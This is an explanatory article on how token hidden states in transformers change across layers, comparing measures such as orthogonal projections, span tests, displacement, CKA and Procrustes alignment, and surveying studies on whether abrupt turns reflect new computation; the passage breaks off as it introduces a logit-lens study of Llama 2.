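# How token representations change from layer to layer in transformers, and whether abrupt jumps mean new computation

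## The residual stream and the question about jumps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words, and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Its layers change this vector one after another, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for every token that might come next. At some layers the vector changes direction much more than at the layers around them, and researchers disagree on whether the model computes something new at such a jump or whether the jump has a more mundane explanation.

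The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because jumps are an obvious way to choose which layers to probe, edit or prune. If jumps mostly come from content changing places, or from how they are measured, researchers who rely on them will choose the wrong layers.

### One token's path through the model

A model given the text "The capital of France is" looks up the last token, "is", in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector of *d* numbers for each item in its vocabulary. Some models add a second vector for the token's position. In small models *d* may be in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

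Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "value" vector for every token up to the current one, mixes these vectors with weights that depend on how well the tokens match, and projects the mixture back to *d* numbers. This is how information about "France" can reach the vector for "is". The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both sublayers add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it.

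Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out these steps for the design that the Llama and Qwen models follow. For one token, and with the numbering shifted so that *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector after layer ℓ, they are:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}),\ \text{context}\big)$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell)\big)$$

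$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is its embedding. The attention and MLP sublayers output $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$, and "context" means the normalized hidden states of the earlier tokens. The layer update is $u_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, which equals $a_\ell + m_\ell$. The last hidden state is the embedding plus all the updates, $h_L = h_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The residual stream is the sequence $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ for one token.

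Norm is a normalization step before each sublayer. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies the result by $\sqrt{d}$, usually with a learned scale for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Because of this step, a sublayer's input depends on the direction of the hidden state but not its length, so doubling every number in $h_{\ell-1}$ would not change $a_\ell$. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the scores for the next token (the logits), $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

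Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Space in the stream is scarce, since a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They report hints that some neurons and heads clear space by removing information, so a large update can be a deletion. The candidates include neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which detect something in the stream and add its negative.

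*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the transformer architecture, points out that the hidden state is a plain sum of sublayer outputs, but that each output depends nonlinearly on what came before. If a researcher adds a vector *v* at layer 10, the hidden state at layer 20 does not simply shift by *v*, because every sublayer in between receives a different input and adds something different. The equation therefore lets researchers calculate exactly what each layer added, but it does not guarantee what effect an addition will have on later layers.

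### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

To say that a layer added something new, one has to say what a hidden state contains. The usual answer is features, properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a representation counts as linear if each feature *i* has a direction $W_i$ and the vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

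$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The weight $x_i$ is how strongly feature *i* is active. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A feature can depend on the input in a complicated way and still have its own direction, since only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear.

There are two reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can pick out or change a direction with little distortion. Normalization also discards a vector's length, so information is more likely to survive it when stored in the vector's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives both arguments but calls the strong claim, that all features are directions of this kind, "almost certainly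 false" for transformers. Some features lie on curved surfaces, and others share a direction. Still, straight directions approximate many features that people can interpret, over a useful range of strengths, and most of the evidence on jumps relies on that approximation.

A model can also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on artificial data. Each network was trained to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and *b* is a learned offset. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more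 of them in overlapping directions. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays small when few features are active at once, and the ReLU removes much of it. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

The toy models left open how far this carries over to real networks, but later work makes a fair case that it does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a model stores and reads out can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, if only a few are active at a time. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, which exceed the model's width by orders of magnitude. The exact count means little, since researchers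 choose how many directions the extraction tool looks for, but the gap is very wide. The directions also need not be as close to perpendicular as possible. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that related features point in more similar directions, in ways that match human ratings of meaning.

Superposition makes "new" harder to define. If the feature directions outnumber the dimensions and span the space, any update can be written as a combination of directions the model already uses. Whether an update adds anything new to a particular token depends on which few features were already active in that token's hidden state.

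### What a rotation leaves unchanged

The individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Suppose *R* is a rotation, or more generally an orthogonal matrix ($R^{\top}R = I$), which preserves all lengths and angles. Replace every hidden state *h* by *Rh*. RMSNorm divides by a length that has not changed, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

If we now multiply every matrix that takes input from the stream by $R^{\top}$ on its input side, and every matrix that adds to the stream by $R$ on its output side, including the embedding and unembedding matrices, the model gives exactly the same predictions. A matrix $W$ that used to compute $Wh$ now computes $WR^{\top}Rh = Wh$, and the matrices that add to the stream now add rotated outputs. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this, and *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) restates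 it for models that normalize before each sublayer. Learned scales and LayerNorm's subtraction of the average break the exact equality unless we first fold both into the neighbouring weights.

The rotation has to be the same everywhere because the model adds $u_{20}$ to $h_{19}$, so both must be in the same coordinates. Gong and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with about a million random weights by measuring the largest change in its next-token probabilities. A shared rotation changed essentially nothing, and swapping RMSNorm for LayerNorm caused only a very small shift, but giving each matrix its own random rotation caused a significant one. Ashkboos and colleagues do use a different rotation at each block, but they then need an extra matrix on the path that carries the old hidden state forward. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix. So it makes sense to compare a token's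 vector before and after layer 20, and any turn between the two comes from the layer rather than from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Lengths and angles are natural things to measure because rotation leaves them unchanged, but they do not show how much a change affects the output. *SliceGPT* uses the freedom to rotate the stream to shrink models. It lines up the least active directions with a few coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, chose directions by how sensitive the output is to them as well as by activity. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, at 30% compression, this cut the divergence from the original model's predictions from 1.58 to 0.94. They also tested disturbances of the same size in different directions, and those in the directions they had estimated to be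 sensitive generally did more damage. A large change in a direction that later layers do not use may therefore affect the output less than a small change in another direction.

### Reading a hidden state before the last layer

The logit lens is a quick way to see what an intermediate hidden state contains. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to that state, as if it were the last one, and shows which next tokens score highest. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, explain that because all layers add to the same stream, the matrix that decodes the final state may also decode earlier ones. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented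 differently at different layers, which makes its output hard to interpret even where it seems to work. If "Paris" first appears under the lens at layer 20, the model may have worked out the answer there, or it may have had the answer earlier in a direction that the unembedding matrix does not pick up.

### A sharp turn at layer 20

Suppose that at layer 20 the vector for "is" turns sharply. The layer may have computed something new. It may have strengthened or erased what was already there, or moved it to another direction. Or the step may be ordinary and only look large because of how it was measured.

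A toy example with three perpendicular directions shows why a change in the hidden state's direction isn't enough to tell whether a jump means new computation. Before layer 20, the hidden state has strength 3 in a direction for "the sentence asks for a capital", strength 4 in a direction for "the country is France", and strength 0 in the third direction, so the state is (3, 4, 0).

| What layer 20 does | Hidden state afterwards | Angle of the turn |
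|---|---|---|
| Erases "France" | (3, 0, 0) | 53° |
| Moves "asks for a capital" to the third direction | (0, 4, 3) | 50° |
| Adds "Paris" in the third direction | (3, 4, 6) | 50° |

The angles are almost the same, but only the last row contains a new answer. A layer can also add a new answer while turning the hidden state very little. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, and if this one had been ten times as long, adding "Paris" at the same strength would have turned it by only 7°, too little to count as a jump.

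A layer performs *new computation* when it produces a result that no earlier layer produced and that is used by later layers or the output. *Reweighting* changes the strength or sign of existing directions without adding content, and includes erasing a direction by reducing its strength to zero. *Relocation* moves existing content into a different direction.

All three definitions depend on what counts as "present". Strictly, no layer adds information about the text, because the tokens determine every later hidden state. But a layer can put a fact into a usable form. A workable test is whether a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained on hidden states, can recover the fact. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims about linear features are well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset.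 A claim such as "layer 20 computes the capital" can't be checked until all four are specified.

Each explanation implies a different result on that test. If layer 20 reweights existing content, a probe trained on layer 19 should still find it in the same direction, but stronger, weaker or with its sign reversed. If layer 20 relocates the content, the probe that worked at layer 19 should fail at layer 20, but a new probe trained on layer 20 should succeed. To count as new computation, the content must be undetectable by probes at every earlier layer and detectable at layer 20, and removing it must change what the model does next. This last condition rules out information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the content may have been present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

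An attention head may copy "Paris" into the vector for "is" from an earlier token, where a lower layer had already worked it out. The content is new to this token but not to the model, so copying alone does not count as new computation here, though combining the copied content with something else to reach a further result does. A single layer has many heads and thousands of neurons, and it can copy, erase and compute in the same update. Csordás and colleagues warn that their own measure, the cosine of the angle between an update and the hidden state it is added to, does not reveal a new feature when the layer strengthens or erases an old one at the same time.

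## How the change made by one layer is measured

The size of a layer's change depends on what it is compared with, and the nearest reference is the hidden state the layer received. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) splits each update into a part parallel to that state and a part orthogonal to it, in order to train image classifiers using only the orthogonal part. The update from any layer of a language model can be split the same way.

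### Splitting an update against the current state

Write *h* for the hidden state before the layer and *u* for the layer update. The parallel component must be a scaled copy of *h*, say α*h*, and the rest of the update must be perpendicular to *h*. Two vectors are perpendicular when their dot product is zero, so

$$h\cdot(u-\alpha h)=0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \alpha=\frac{h\cdot u}{h\cdot h}.$$

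The two components are then

$$u_{\parallel}=\frac{h\cdot u}{h\cdot h}\,h, \qquad u_{\perp}=u-u_{\parallel}.$$

The parallel and orthogonal components of the update are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the update. Researchers can therefore calculate the orthogonal component's share of that total.

The hidden state after the layer is $(1+\alpha)h+u_{\perp}$. A positive α lengthens the old state, an α between −1 and 0 shortens it, and an α below −1 reverses it. As long as 1 + α is positive, the state turns by an angle θ with

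$$\tan\theta=\frac{\|u_{\perp}\|}{(1+\alpha)\,\|h\|}.$$

In the earlier example, the hidden state is (3, 4, 0), and its three directions stand for "asks for a capital", "France" and "Paris". If the layer adds (0.6, 0.8, 2), the dot product of state and update is 5 and the squared length of the state is 25, so α is 5/25 = 0.2. The parallel component is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the orthogonal component is (0, 0, 2). Their squared lengths are 1 and 4, so 80% of the update's squared length is orthogonal. The new state is (3.6, 4.8, 2), which is at an angle of 18.4° to the old one.

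The parallel component can't turn the state by itself, but it changes how far the orthogonal component turns it. If the layer had added (−1.8, −2.4, 2), the orthogonal component would still have been (0, 0, 2), but the old state would have shrunk to 40% of its length and the turn would have been 45°. A layer can therefore turn the state more sharply by erasing more of the old state, without adding any more "Paris".

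Two choices made before any projection affect the result. The first is whether to split each token's update separately or to join all the vectors of an input into one long vector and split that; Oh and colleagues use both versions. In the joined version, the perpendicular part only has to be perpendicular to the joined state, so one token's share of it can still lie along that token's own state if another token's share offsets it. Studying single tokens therefore requires the separate split. The second choice is whether to measure the change across a whole layer or across each sublayer. If attention adds (0, 0, 2) and the MLP then adds (0, 0, −2), both sublayers made a change but the layer update is zero.

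### Splitting it against every earlier state

Oh and colleagues call the orthogonal component the "novel" part of an update, but it is new only relative to the current state. The token's representation may have had a component in the same direction ten layers earlier and lost it since. A stricter test compares the update with the span of earlier states, which is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding scaled copies of those states.

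Subtracting the part along each earlier state in turn would not work, because the states overlap and the same content would be subtracted more than once. The Gram-Schmidt procedure avoids this by first replacing the states with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that have the same span:

1. Divide the first state $h_0$ by its length to get $e_1$.
2. Subtract from $h_1$ its part along $e_1$, which is $(e_1\cdot h_1)e_1$, and divide what is left by its length to get $e_2$.
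3. Do the same with each later state, subtracting its parts along all the *e* vectors found so far. If nothing is left, skip the state, since it adds no dimension.
4. Subtract from the update its parts along all *k* of the resulting vectors:

$$r=u-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(e_i\cdot u)\,e_i.$$

The share of the update outside the span is $\|r\|^2/\|u\|^2$. Since each hidden state is the embedding plus the updates so far, the earlier states have the same span as the embedding and all earlier updates. A share of zero means the layer added a linear combination of those vectors.

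If the token has one earlier state, (3, 4, −2), its history is (3, 4, −2) followed by (3, 4, 0). The vector $e_1$ points along (3, 4, −2). Subtracting from the current state its part along $e_1$ leaves (12, 16, 50)/29, so $e_2$ points along (6, 8, 25). The update (0.6, 0.8, 2) has a part (3, 4, −2)/29 along $e_1$ and a part (72, 96, 300)/145 along $e_2$. These parts add up to exactly (0.6, 0.8, 2), so the remainder is zero.

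The update equals the earlier state subtracted from 1.2 times the current state, so it lies entirely within the span, although 80% of it is orthogonal to the current state. The previous layer had raised the "Paris" direction from −2 to 0. This layer raises it by 2 again and strengthens everything else by a fifth. Describing the update as 80% orthogonal is therefore incomplete without saying what it is orthogonal to.

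The span test is stricter, but it doesn't separate new computation from reweighting either. Suppose the layer adds (1, 0, 0) to the same token. This only reweights one feature, strengthening "asks for a capital" from 3 to 4, but 64% of the update lies outside the span because the token's first two features have always been in the ratio 3 to 4, and no mixture of its earlier states can change that ratio. The test can also miss new computation. If the layer in the worked example was the first to work out the answer, its share outside the span would still be zero, because the token once had a negative value along the "Paris" direction.

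Gram-Schmidt is also numerically unreliable when hidden states are nearly parallel, as neighbouring ones often are. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that the method breaks down exactly when one vector is a combination of the others, and uses a regularized version in practice. Two states with a cosine of 0.99 leave a remainder of only 14% of the length. With more states, the remainders can shrink until step 3 turns rounding errors into directions. Researchers therefore need to discard remainders below some threshold, and the result can depend on the threshold they choose.

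### How much is orthogonal by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the space has *d* dimensions, a random update has on average *k*/*d* of its squared length inside a given span of *k* dimensions. To derive this, we can choose coordinates so that the first *k* axes cover the span. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and by symmetry each contributes 1/*d* on average, so the first *k* contribute *k*/*d*.

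*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B as having 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Before the last layer, a token has 32 earlier states, counting the embedding. A random update would have on average 32/4,096, or about 0.8%, of its squared length inside the span of those states, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If a layer's update has 5% inside the span, that is more than six times this chance level, so the layer reuses old directions far more than a random update would, even though the 95% outside may make it look like a source of new directions. The chance level rises with depth, from 1/4,096 at the first layer, because the token has more earlier states.

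A random vector is a lenient baseline, though, because real hidden states do not fill their space evenly. If both the states and the updates kept to the same 400 dimensions, an otherwise random update would have 8% of its squared length inside the span. A baseline from the model's own data is safer, such as the projection of each update onto the earlier states of a different token. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, measures overlap as the share of one component that lies inside another's subspace, and reports null values beside its overlaps. *Representations in Motion* (2026) takes the cosine between two directions at every layer and records the largest drop from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second. Picking the largest drop favours large values even in noise, so the study compares the real drop with the distribution of drops from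 10,000 shuffles of the labels behind the directions.

The chance baseline depends on the measure as well as the number of dimensions. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also considers 32 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but measures how much of their variation the three most important directions capture. The value expected by chance is about 10%, far above 0.8%, because the three directions are chosen to fit those same 32 vectors.

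### One token's history or many tokens

A direction can be new to one token and ordinary for the layer. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, compares updates with a subspace that comes from many tokens. For a chosen token, Yoo finds other tokens with similar hidden states at the same layer and fits a map that predicts the next hidden state from the current one, token by token, with no exchange between them. The *k* most important output directions of this map form the subspace. If they are the columns of a matrix $U_k$, the share of an update inside it is

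$$\frac{\|U_k^{\top}u\|^2}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Yoo tried this with one, four and eight directions on small models, including DistilGPT2 and Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, as well as Mamba models, which have no attention. Almost all of the update lay inside the subspace, but much less of the map's error in predicting the new hidden state did.

This share can give a different result from the span test. When "Paris" first becomes active in one token, the update may lie well outside that token's own span but still inside Yoo's subspace, if similar tokens regularly receive the same addition. Checking whether the direction is new to the token requires that token's own history, while checking whether the addition is typical requires other tokens. The subspace also needs a cut-off, because otherwise the hidden states of more than *d* tokens would usually span the whole space and every update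 would lie entirely inside it.

The share for the full update is high partly because Yoo fits the map to the results of such updates. Yoo also replaced the real hidden state with the map's prediction and ran the remaining layers. Larger prediction errors tended to come with larger changes in the output, and average rank correlations ranged from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70M. Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part the map can't predict. The correlation supports this only weakly, because a larger error disturbs the hidden state more, and larger disturbances usually change the output more.

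### Size, cosine and displacement

For a single token there are simpler measures. Csordás and colleagues use the relative update size, $\|u\|/\|h\|$, and the cosine between update and state,

$$\cos(u,h)=\frac{u\cdot h}{\|u\|\,\|h\|}.$$

The cosine is positive when the layer lengthens the state along the state's existing direction, which they interpret as strengthening features, and negative when the layer shortens it, which they interpret as erasing features. They also measure each sublayer separately, comparing the MLP's output with the state after attention.

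Displacement compares the hidden state before the layer with the one after it. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, define it as

$$\Psi_\ell=1-\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)\big).$$

The measure is 0 if the representation's direction stays the same, 0.5 if it turns by a right angle and 1 if it reverses completely. A "jump rate" sums up the measure's increases near the end of the model.

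Displacement adds nothing to the other two measures for a single token. If *r* is the relative update size and *c* the cosine between update and state, then

$$\tan\theta=\frac{r\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+rc}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. In the worked example *r* and *c* both happen to be 0.447, which gives the 18.4° from before and a displacement of 0.026. But many combinations of *r* and *c* give the same angle, so displacement alone can't show whether the layer made a large update or a smaller one that also erased part of the old state.

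A profile of displacements also looks more abrupt than a profile of angles. Displacement equals $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the displacement. Shibata and colleagues found that most middle layers of open models have a displacement under 0.1, but a layer in that range can still make a turn of up to 37°. A turn of 0.45 radians (26°) has a displacement of 0.05, and a right angle has a displacement of 0.5. The right angle is therefore 3.5 times as large when measured by angle, but ten times as large when measured by displacement. If a jump is defined as a change five times as large as those in the surrounding layers, a right-angle turn among 26° turns is a jump in displacement but not in angle.

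Comparing only neighbouring layers also hides slow change. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the cosine between hidden states is high for neighbouring layers, as expected when each layer adds to the old state, but low between early layers and the last one. Twenty turns of 26° in unrelated directions would reduce the cosine with the starting direction to about 0.12. A hidden state can therefore end up pointing in a mostly new direction without a jump at any layer.

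### Comparing whole layers with CKA and Procrustes alignment

The remaining measures use many tokens or texts at once. Stack the hidden states of *n* inputs at one layer as the rows of a matrix *H*, do the same for another layer to get *H*′, and subtract each column's average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give centered kernel alignment (CKA) as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,H')=\frac{\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top}H\|_F\;\|H'^{\top}H'\|_F},$$

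where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to think of it. For each layer, write a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, if we treat each as one long list of numbers. It is near 1 when inputs that were similar at one layer are similar at the other, to the same relative degree.

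CKA equals 1 exactly when one layer's centred states are a rotated (or mirrored) and rescaled copy of the other's. Ignoring these differences is useful when comparing separately trained models, because their coordinates are arbitrary, but it can hide important changes between two layers of one model. Suppose layer 20 moves the feature "asks for a capital" to an unused direction in every token and changes nothing else. The dot products stay the same, so CKA is 1, but a later sublayer that reads the feature from its old direction would no longer detect it. CKA is also unaffected by adding the same vector to every token, because subtracting the average removes it.

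A high CKA value also tells us little about what the layers added. Gahtan and colleagues use an idealized model as a reference for effective depth, their whole-model measure. In this model, all updates have the same spread and are uncorrelated with one another, so the CKA between layer ℓ and a later layer *m* is ℓ/*m*. Layers 20 and 21 would have a CKA of 0.95, even though the update between them is uncorrelated with all the others. They compare hidden states because those are what later layers receive, and treat the updates as a separate subject.

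Orthogonal Procrustes alignment splits the change between two layers into a rotation and a remainder. It looks for the one rotation that brings all the states of the first layer as close as possible to those of the second. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the method to align a model's hidden states for different languages, and the same mathematics applies to layers. With *A* and *B* as the centred states before and after, the problem is

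$$\min_{R}\;\|AR-B\|_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^{\top}R=I.$$

Multiplying out the square gives $\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^{\top}A^{\top}B)$. A rotation does not change the lengths in *A*, so only the trace depends on *R*, and the best *R* makes it as large as possible. If $A^{\top}B$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with *U* and *V* orthogonal and Σ diagonal, then the best choice is $R=UV^{\top}$, which can include a reflection. The remainder is $\|AR-B\|_F$, usually given relative to the size of *B*. If layer 20 only relocates a feature in every token, *R* accounts for the whole change and the remainder is zero.

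The remainder includes changes in length unless the researcher rescales the states first. If a layer doubled every hidden state, the best rotation would be no rotation at all, and the remainder would be half the size of *B*. Using few inputs causes another problem. A hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and about equally long, so a rotation can carry them almost exactly onto any other hundred such vectors. The two sets' dot-product tables are also almost the same, which pushes CKA towards 1. Gahtan and colleagues avoided this by using 10,000 passages, more than the number of dimensions in any of their models.

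They also cite earlier work by Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found a Procrustes similarity above 0.99 between neighbouring layers. The similarity dropped substantially when those researchers removed the part carried over from the previous layer by addition. Much of the high similarity therefore comes from that carried-over part, so it is poor evidence that the update itself is simple.

The best rotation from layer 1 to layer 2, followed by the best one from layer 2 to layer 3, need not be the best one from layer 1 to layer 3. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) handles this by rotating all layers at once towards a common average. Comparing layers with each other also can't show whether the states turn towards or away from the directions that the unembedding matrix uses, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) measures the angle to those directions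 directly. *Everyone Was Right* gives a reason to check this. It found that a word's part of speech accounted for a larger share of the variation in the last hidden state after the unembedding matrix was applied than before. A matrix that amplifies some directions more than others changes all such shares.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share orthogonal to the current state | Change beyond lengthening or shortening the state | Whether the token had the direction earlier |
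| Share outside the span of earlier states | Directions that no mixture of the token's earlier states gives | New results along old directions; it also counts reweighting of one feature as outside |
| Relative update size | Large additions and large deletions | The direction of the change |
| Cosine of update and state | Lengthening or shortening along the current state | New content that arrives together with erasing or strengthening |
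| Displacement | Turns of the whole hidden state | Pure changes of length, small additions to a long state, and the cause of the turn |
| CKA | Changes in which inputs are similar to each other | Shared rotation, shared shifts, overall scale |
| Procrustes alignment | How much of a change one shared rotation explains | What happens to single tokens, and whether later layers use the change |

### The usual profile from first layer to last

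Most studies find larger changes at both ends of a model than in between. Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, measured six instruction-tuned models on code generation and translation. Their "relative displacement" measures how far the states move, so it appears to be closer to relative update size than to the angle-based displacement above. It was typically larger in early and late layers than in the middle third, and within each model it barely varied between conditions. That stability is reassuring because *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) warns that cosines between token states are sensitive to minor changes in prompt formatting.

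Bhattacharya and Kolli's Procrustes results make the profile harder to explain by shared rotation. The size of the rotation was nearly constant over depth, while the remainder varied and peaked at the last transition. If the last layer mainly relocated content in the same way for every token, we would expect more rotation there, not a larger remainder. The peak could still come partly from changes in length. The displacement and remainder at the final layer were also larger for translation into other languages than for translation into English. Bhattacharya and Kolli describe these findings as geometric regularities and do not claim that they measure computational effort or explain what causes the pattern.

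Angles show a similar pattern. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M turn hidden states by close to 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between made small and fairly even turns, close to an idealized profile of 0.45 radians (about 26°) per layer. The hidden states of the other 0.4% hardly turned in these middle layers, and the tokens in this group that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller turns, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the first and last layers' turns stayed about as large.

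The large first turn is partly a matter of vector length. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed random tokens to GPT-2 and found that the average length of the vectors grew 10.9-fold at the first layer. A perpendicular update large enough to cause that growth would turn the embedding by 85° without erasing any of it. Consistent with this, the study found cosines close to zero between the embedding and every later layer.

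The pattern in the middle layers differs between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative update size stayed fairly level through the first half and dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. They point out that some decline follows from the architecture. Before training, normalization gives every sublayer's output the same expected length, while the hidden state keeps growing, so later layers tend to change its direction less. If all updates were equally long and perpendicular to one another, and the embedding negligible, layer 2 would turn the state by 45° and layer 32 by 10°. This effect would explain large early turns and a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop in the middle or a rise at the end.

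The training task also affects the profile. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks. They compared neighbouring layers with PWCCA, a similarity score that ignores any invertible linear change, not just rotations. The change between layers shrank steadily from bottom to top in the translation model, but not in the models trained to predict the next word or a hidden word.

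A direct way to separate the effects of training from those of architecture is to measure an untrained model. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, compared trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 150 short prompts. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and measured the cosine between neighbouring layers. In trained GPT-2, the cosine was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. They call these phases encoding, elaboration and output preparation. The untrained versions had random weights throughout, although the paper calls them the "random embeddings" control. In these models the cosine stayed above 0.92 at every layer, a turn of less than 23°, and the three phases were absent.

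If this result holds, neither high dimensionality nor adding updates is enough to produce the large turns at the two ends. This fits Shibata and colleagues' finding that the turn at the last layer of Pythia and OLMo models grows during training. But the phases may not be the stages of computation that their names suggest, because training could also produce large turns by changing vector lengths or relocating content. The value of 0.92 also depends on the size of the random weights, because weights that gave larger updates would have turned the untrained states further.

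The same researchers measured curvature, the angle between one update and the next. It averaged 0.71 to 0.83 radians on prompts with several reasoning steps and 0.27 to 0.31 on small variations in wording. With random weights, the difference between types of prompt shrank to less than 0.05. The researchers suggest that curvature tracks how much computation a task needs, but the prompts differ in more than difficulty, and they call their findings observational. Angles this small would also mean that neighbouring updates point in fairly similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found large angles and only weak correlation between neighbouring updates in Pythia-410M. Different models and averaging over tokens may explain some of this discrepancy.

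A more basic reason to treat the paper's numbers with caution is that the caption of its figure on ambiguous words refers to "mock data" and gives a 6.5-fold separation between the two meanings, while the main text reports up to 5.6-fold. The untrained control is the right kind of test, but it should be repeated, preferably on larger models and with single tokens, before anyone relies heavily on the 0.92 figure. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* has a suitable design. It recorded the last token's hidden states for 1,000 text samples in OLMo 3 7B at random initialization, partway through pretraining and at the end of it, so the model serves as its own control.

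## The case that jumps mark new stages of computation

Mundane causes can produce a sharp turn in the hidden state, a change in what researchers can read from it, or a change in how the model reacts when they alter it. A mundane cause is less likely if all three changes happen at the same layer. Suppose that at layer 20 the vector for "is" turns sharply and "Paris" becomes readable from it for the first time. Suppose also that from this layer on, altering the vector for "France" no longer affects the answer, but altering the vector for "is" does. Vector length alone might explain the turn, but not why the model stopped depending on "France" at the same layer. The simplest explanation would be that the model has finished gathering information and begun to form its answer.

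For this argument to work, the three changes have to coincide in the same model, and researchers have to locate each of them separately.

### When the next token becomes readable

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. In their main task, the prompt gave four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to measure the probability of each translation at every layer.

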